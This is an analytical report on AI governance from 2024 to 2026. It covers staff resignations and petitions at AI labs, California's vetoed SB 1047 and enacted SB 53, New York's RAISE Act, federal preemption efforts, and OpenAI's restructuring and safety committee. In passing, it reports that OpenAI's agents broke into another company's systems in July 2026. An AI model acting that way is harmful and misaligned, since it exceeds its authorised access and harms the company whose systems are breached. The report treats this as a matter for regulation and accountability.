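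Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by extending the "substantial and specific" standard to employees of AI companies and stopping employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and would also protect contractors. The amendment was still a proposal by late August, more than two years after the 13 employees had asked for the right to warn.

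### Dissent spreads in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reports that he intended to write poetry. American Bazaar quotes Sharma as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* adds that he described pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter was vague about Anthropic itself, which made it hard for the company to act on, and no change there is traceable to it.

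In July more than a thousand people signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the count on 28 July, and it later reached 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. Newspapers often overstated the request by describing the letter as a call to slow down.

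Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the petition, so it was not a protest by staff against their bosses. None of the signatories had to ask their own employer for anything, because the petition was addressed to Washington. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, Thinking Machines, said he would also like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Google gave a general statement about developing AI safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, according to a Bloomberg report that a Chinese news site relayed (凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026)).

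Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his equity there would vest. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

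Coxon did not allege specific misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads work on alignment there (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), made a more damaging statement. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

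Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams saw and could publish without its editorial control. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. In October, Anthropic announced that it could require narrow redactions but could not veto a report. The evaluators had started work by November.

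Letting critics in and allowing them to publish is a real concession, especially for a company about to sell shares to the public. But the resignation was probably not the only cause. Amodei gave other reasons, including a series of safety incidents and the growing ability of models to help build their successors. His plan also covered standards for democratic countries and negotiations with authoritarian ones, which would be a lot to work out in four days. Coxon may have hastened the announcement or made it harder to weaken. The evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop Anthropic from going ahead.

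In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These anonymous accounts cannot establish what share of the staff holds these views, but they show that the debate had moved from how to release the models to whether to build them.

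OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Six days later, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described it as a sequel to his September essay. If the spokesperson meant the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before the earlier article came out, so publicity from that article cannot have been the cause. The internal arguments that the article described had been going on for some time and could still have contributed.

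### Whether resignations remove the wrong people

Hirschman's worry that departures remove an organization's strongest critics applies directly to safety staff. When Leike left OpenAI, the company lost the person with the best claim to the computing power it had promised his team, and it broke up the team within days. An employee who objects to a risky release can argue against it beforehand, while a former employee may learn about it from the news. Repeated departures can also concentrate cautious researchers at Anthropic, leaving other companies with fewer people who will object.

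Some people who left have gone on to influence lawmakers. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Mitchell and Helen Toner. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, and Toner both reviewed the report by Bommasani and colleagues that preceded SB 53. After Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But a week later, neither that proposal nor two other Senate bills on AI safety had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

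Employees can reach politicians without resigning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53.

Founding a competitor has had larger effects, but it is hard to say whether they favour caution. Anthropic gave safety researchers an alternative employer and, according to Amodei, pushed other companies to copy good practices. It also added another well-funded company to the race that Coxon resigned over. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but maintains that the strategy has worked overall. No one can observe what OpenAI would have done since 2021 without Anthropic as a competitor.

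The change to OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest success, and Kokotajlo achieved it by leaving and refusing to sign. It makes later dissent less risky, so its value depends partly on whether others speak out. None of the resignations demonstrably made a company cancel a model or provide the computing power it had promised.

That record may understate what staff achieve by staying. Hubinger criticised his employer in public and kept his post, and outsiders rarely find out when a researcher wins an argument in a meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection such people need to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone inside challenged them. Readers could use that figure to judge whether a company loses more when its critics resign than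 it gains from the attention they attract.

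## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the narrower law that followed

By 2024 several AI companies had promised to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities, but they faced no specific penalty for breaking that promise. SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have created one. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Most leading American developers are based in California and there was no federal law, so these two bills came closer than anything else to national regulation.

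### The terms of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered new models made by giving a covered model a large amount of further training, at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

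SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and be able to shut down both the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, publish a redacted version, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

SB 1047 would then have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally except for training and evaluation.

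SB 1047 would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order. The bill's safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government.

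### What the August amendments removed

Wiener narrowed the bill two weeks before the final votes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of a group that backed the bill, lists the changes. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. He also removed the threat of perjury charges from the compliance statements. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, rather than provide "reasonable assurance", the stricter and less familiar standard in earlier drafts. Several of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

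The most important amendment limited when the attorney general could seek a fine. The earlier draft allowed one for a violation that had not yet hurt anyone, while the amended bill required actual harm or an imminent threat. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* describes this as a shift of liability from before an event to after it.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing power for a model. Its safety plan promises to test whether the model can help attackers disable a power grid, but managers skip the test to meet a launch date. The earlier draft would have let the attorney general seek a fine for the skipped test alone, but the final bill allowed this only if the release posed an imminent threat. He could still have asked a court to block the release, though Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against a threat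 of irreparable injury. He might have learned about the missing test from the yearly audit.

If criminals had used the model to shut down part of the grid, causing $600 million of damage, the attorney general could have sued for up to $50 million in penalties, plus damages. A court would have decided whether the company took reasonable care by considering how good its plan was, whether it followed the plan, and how the plan compared with competitors' plans. Without SB 1047, victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have no statute defining the developer's duties and perhaps no record of which tests it ran.

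Anthropic preferred penalties after the fact because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It wanted companies to be free to experiment but to fear the consequences of failure. This approach is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for. It is weaker against a catastrophe, which might cost more than the company is worth and which no later penalty could undo.

### The fight over the bill

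The Senate approved an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. After a summer of lobbying, the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate risks to national security. Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. He added that companies could not escape the law by moving, since it would cover developers doing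 business in California wherever they were based. Kwon's argument for national rules was weaker because Congress was not close to passing any.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls it unusual for federal politicians to intervene in a state bill. The members argued that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law, and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while doing little about existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

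Anthropic neither opposed nor fully endorsed the bill. In July it offered support if Wiener made certain changes. After he made many of them, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic was not certain. The letter helped Wiener because it undercut the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill. Anthropic had also helped remove from the bill the power to fine a company before anyone was hurt.

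Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers signed a statement in favour. They argued that companies had already promised this kind of testing and should be required to do it. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a way to act before AI helped someone attack infrastructure or build a weapon.

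Academics raised some of the more substantial objections. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights, which university researchers depend on. (Li had recently founded an AI company, but it was far too small for the bill to cover.) Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can copy and modify them once they are public. The bill dealt with part of Li's concern by requiring a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled. But developers still had to take care that cheaply modified copies were safe, and anyone who has the weights can often train the safeguards away at little cost. A company with a dangerous model might therefore have been unable to publish its weights lawfully. Li saw this as a threat to open research, but many supporters thought the bill should have this effect.

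Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton had made a deeper criticism that spring in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argued that testing a model alone cannot establish whether it is safe, because a request for a persuasive email may not show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They concluded that defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters. Their argument is convincing for fraud but less so for detailed help with a biological weapon, where almost no legitimate user needs the answer and there may be no equivalent of an email filter.

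### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security".

Governor Newsom was right that size is a poor proxy for risk, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. Outside estimates suggest that training its base model took roughly a thirtieth of the computing power specified in the bill's threshold. Regulators could have adjusted that threshold every year from 2027, but they could not have lowered the requirement that training cost at least $100 million, so a dangerous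 model that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

That is a reason to cover more models, but Newsom used it to reject rules for the largest ones. The bill used size as a rough filter to decide which developers had to run tests, and the tests would have measured the risk. The largest models are also usually the first to gain new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Newsom accepted the same threshold of 10^26 calculations when he signed SB 53 a year later. He could fairly reply that an imprecise filter matters less when the law imposes lighter duties, but this suggests that SB 1047's heavier duties troubled him at least as much as its filter.

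Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone deployed it in a risky setting. The bill did not require a separate safety test for each function. A developer had to assess the model for critical harms and could then offer it for ordinary uses such as recipes and homework. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that rules about use come too late, because nobody can enforce them on every user once a dangerous model is available. Such rules work better for banks and hospitals, which regulators already supervise, than for criminals.

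Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. This was a defensible reason to wait in 2024, but it relied on federal work that the next administration could redirect. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute and narrowed its mission.

Newsom did not adopt the industry's main argument. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in matters of national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. It is impossible to tell from the message how far lobbying influenced him, but the veto spared the companies every duty in the bill for the time being.

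### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 built on the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the idea behind the law is that companies know the most about their own models, so they choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state gains some means of checking. Lawmakers then use what they learn to write better rules. Some contributors to the paper have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

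SB 53 covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

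A developer that releases a new or substantially changed frontier model must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to hire any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

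SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Large developers must also send that office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects some whistleblowers.

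A large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million in late amendments, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The same amendments made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm and removed the internal risk assessments from public view. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

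The fine is tiny for these companies. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, or about $1 million every five minutes. Under SB 1047, the developer that skipped its power-grid test would have risked up to $50 million once the attack happened. Under SB 53, it would risk $1 million for breaking its own framework, even if no attack took place.

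SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. But companies still write their own frameworks, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the commitments vague. It also does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model or require an audit.

### The enforcement record

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had classified as having "high" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions,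 and that OpenAI had released it without them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The framework may have allowed both readings, which is the difficulty with penalising companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves. Still, SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, when a year earlier it could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it interpreted its own commitment, but the model stayed on the market and no sanction followed.

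The attorney general does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 since then. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho reports. Companies may have reported other incidents, but the public would not know, because the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised summaries and the first is not due until 2027.

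No one has yet shown that SB 53 caused a developer to delay, alter or abandon a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks since 2023, so for them the law mostly added a legal risk to an existing practice. It may have mattered more to companies that had disclosed less. Listed companies also have more to fear than the fine, because a finding that they lied about catastrophic risk could help investors sue them.

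### New York and the money in politics

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

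The amended law is still somewhat stricter than California's. When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Meanwhile, investors and companies were putting money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light national regulation over separate state laws. That November the fund said its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public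 First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

Leading the Future's initial budget was more than a hundred times the maximum fine under SB 53. Nobody can show that the money changed a particular vote, and Hochul had her own reasons for wanting New York's law to match California's. But a legislator who sees such a fund target a colleague learns that sponsoring a bill may make them a target too.

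Some campaigners also faced pressure from OpenAI's lawyers. Nathan Calvin, who had moved to Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about the bill as part of its legal battle with Musk. The Midas Project also received a subpoena. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. These small nonprofits had to deal with the company's legal demands while campaigning to regulate it.

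### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them.

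An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a president can discourage states from passing laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called it unfixable, and he withdrew it.

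The most serious proposal in Congress offers federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, with heavier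 duties for larger developers.

The audits would go further than SB 53, but states could not respond if the federal rules proved too weak. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That is a fair concern about AI regulation in general, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York deliberately copied much of the law.

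Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect that Democratic control could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. In California, a new bill called the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 7 December 2026). The bill would restore the outside scrutiny that California lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

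## The attorneys general and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

Under SB 53, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek at most $1 million for each violation. Charity law is much older and gave him far more power over OpenAI, which began as a charity. When OpenAI's leaders tried to free the business from the charity's control, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the authority to stop them.

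### How charity law gave two officials leverage

A charity's directors must use donated money for the stated purpose it was given for. The intended beneficiaries are usually too numerous or scattered to sue the directors, so American states give that job to the attorney general.

OpenAI registered its nonprofit in Delaware, so that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there. The California Attorney General (2025) later signed a memorandum with OpenAI that cites a state law making his office primarily responsible for supervising such assets, even when the nonprofit is from another state.

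An attorney general can ask whether a charity is getting a fair price for something valuable and whether it may sell it at all. OpenAI's critics concentrated on the second question. Not For Private Gain is a campaign whose organisers include lawyers at Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. In *An Open Letter*, the campaign told the two attorneys general that control over advanced AI was essential to the charity's purpose, so giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public and exceed the organisation's legal powers. If that was right, the charity could not lawfully give up control at any price.

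The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic, Google and xAI began as for-profit companies, so no attorney general supervises them on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries.

### The first plan and its reversal

News that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control broke in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Jennings opened her review on 9 October, and OpenAI published the plan in December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise enough capital, and that the company's success would give the nonprofit more money.

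In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the central part of this plan. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit's board made this decision after consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice also attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

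The account is believable, even though both sides had reasons to give it. The officials wanted credit and OpenAI wanted their approval, but OpenAI had publicly committed itself to the opposite course five months earlier and still needed the capital.

Musk was also suing OpenAI, and twelve former employees had filed a brief against the plan. A coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups claims, in a press release from the Economic Security Project, to have been a driving force behind Bonta's investigation. These groups could not block the plan themselves, so any influence they had probably came through the attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit was a separate threat and may have contributed.

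The officials negotiated the details for almost six more months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. OpenAI signed the memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, and the restructuring went ahead the next day, when Delaware announced it would not object either. Bonta said his office had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and make safety a priority (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

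### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

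The Foundation can also dismiss directors, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation started with 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. If votes follow those holdings, the other investors would need the Foundation or Microsoft to vote with them to reach two-thirds. That protection will weaken if new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

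The most unusual concession is that on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", rather than do the balancing that a PBC normally requires. Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computer systems, and a two-month delay to improve its safeguards would lose the company $1 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the loss to shareholders.

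A director could still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors, which requires revenue. The rule would be hard to enforce against a director who sincerely believed this. It also doesn't cover decisions such as lobbying, where profit and the mission may conflict just as sharply.

Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. The removal has less legal effect than it might seem, because the memorandum binds the company to the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate and separately requires the rule on safety decisions.

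The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board is responsible for those decisions. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

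The committee already had similar powers under a September 2024 board resolution. The attorneys general kept it inside the nonprofit and made it harder for OpenAI to weaken it unnoticed, because OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

California must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a sale of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. The memorandum sets no fines, but Bonta can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent.

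These terms give the attorneys general unusual insight into a frontier developer. They can question OpenAI's leaders regularly and go to court if the Foundation neglects its duties, so the arrangement goes beyond answerability. But they do not approve individual models, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell them when the SSC delays one. In November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over that July's security breach. However, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charitable parent.

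### What the nonprofit gave up

The agreements kept much more nonprofit control than the December 2024 plan would have, but gave up much of what the nonprofit had held under OpenAI's 2019 structure. The table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Extends to management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
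| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
| Artificial general intelligence | Nonprofit decides how to govern it | No special role for nonprofit | No special role beyond the powers above |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No mention of caps | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

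The nonprofit's largest financial loss was the removal of the cap on profits. Transformer reports that under the old structure any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit. An investor who had put in $10 million could have received at most $1 billion. The cap was meant for the case in which OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, and it would have mattered only then. If AI came to produce much of the world's wealth, most of OpenAI's share would have gone to the nonprofit.

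In return, the Foundation received ordinary shares and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI argues that this makes the Foundation "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thought a fair exchange would have left the Foundation with more than half the company. Outsiders cannot properly check either position because OpenAI has not published the size of the warrant or the full details of the old caps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that in December 2026 The New York Times called the Foundation the largest charity in the United States.

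The warrant may also affect the committee's judgement. Its members sit on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation gains a great deal if the company grows quickly. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about when to release a model.

The May 2025 reversal still meets the test for a constraint better than most cases. The attorneys general could have gone to court to block the plan, and they used that power to bargain. OpenAI dropped its announced plan to make the company fully independent, and by December 2026 the Foundation had kept control for more than a year. It is less certain how much the concession hurt OpenAI, because investors probably cared most about having ordinary shares with unlimited returns, and they got them.

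### Two delayed models

The best evidence that the Foundation has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript. Kolter said the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model, and that the company had not pushed back.

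Kolter had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's executives would have known if he was wrong. His testimony partly answers the objection from Rosenbacke and colleagues that an unused power to stop a release is only a claim. The SSC has delayed models, though nobody has shown that it has permanently stopped one.

It is harder to tell whether the delays constrained OpenAI. The committee clearly had the power to require them, and it at least asked for them. Delaying a frontier model usually hurts a company, since customers may go to a competitor, but how much depends on the length of the delay. In his quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models or say how long they were delayed. A week spent finishing a test would matter much less than three months spent rebuilding safeguards. It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed the models before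 releasing them, so the delays may have had no lasting effect.

The dates of the delays are also missing. The SSC had its powers before the restructuring, so one or both delays could have happened before October 2025. Any delay before then would show that the committee worked, but not that the attorneys general had made a difference.

The lack of pushback may mean that executives accepted the committee's authority even when they disagreed, which is how a strong check should work. It may also mean that they agreed with the requests or could easily grant them, and OpenAI's own safety staff might have recommended the same delays. A case in which management objected and the committee prevailed would be much better evidence that the committee can constrain management.

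In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) argues that leading AI companies all put money before mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. The SSC's delays could be an exception. OpenAI could help settle whether they are by publishing each delay's date, length and general reason, probably without revealing how to misuse a model.

### Nearly the same people on both boards

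When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation had the power to dismiss the company's directors, but its board would mostly have been dismissing its own members. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties, but this does not remove the conflict.

Directors who sit on both boards will at least see the company's papers, which is an advantage because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that management told them too little. But serving on both boards also means that directors must judge their own decisions.

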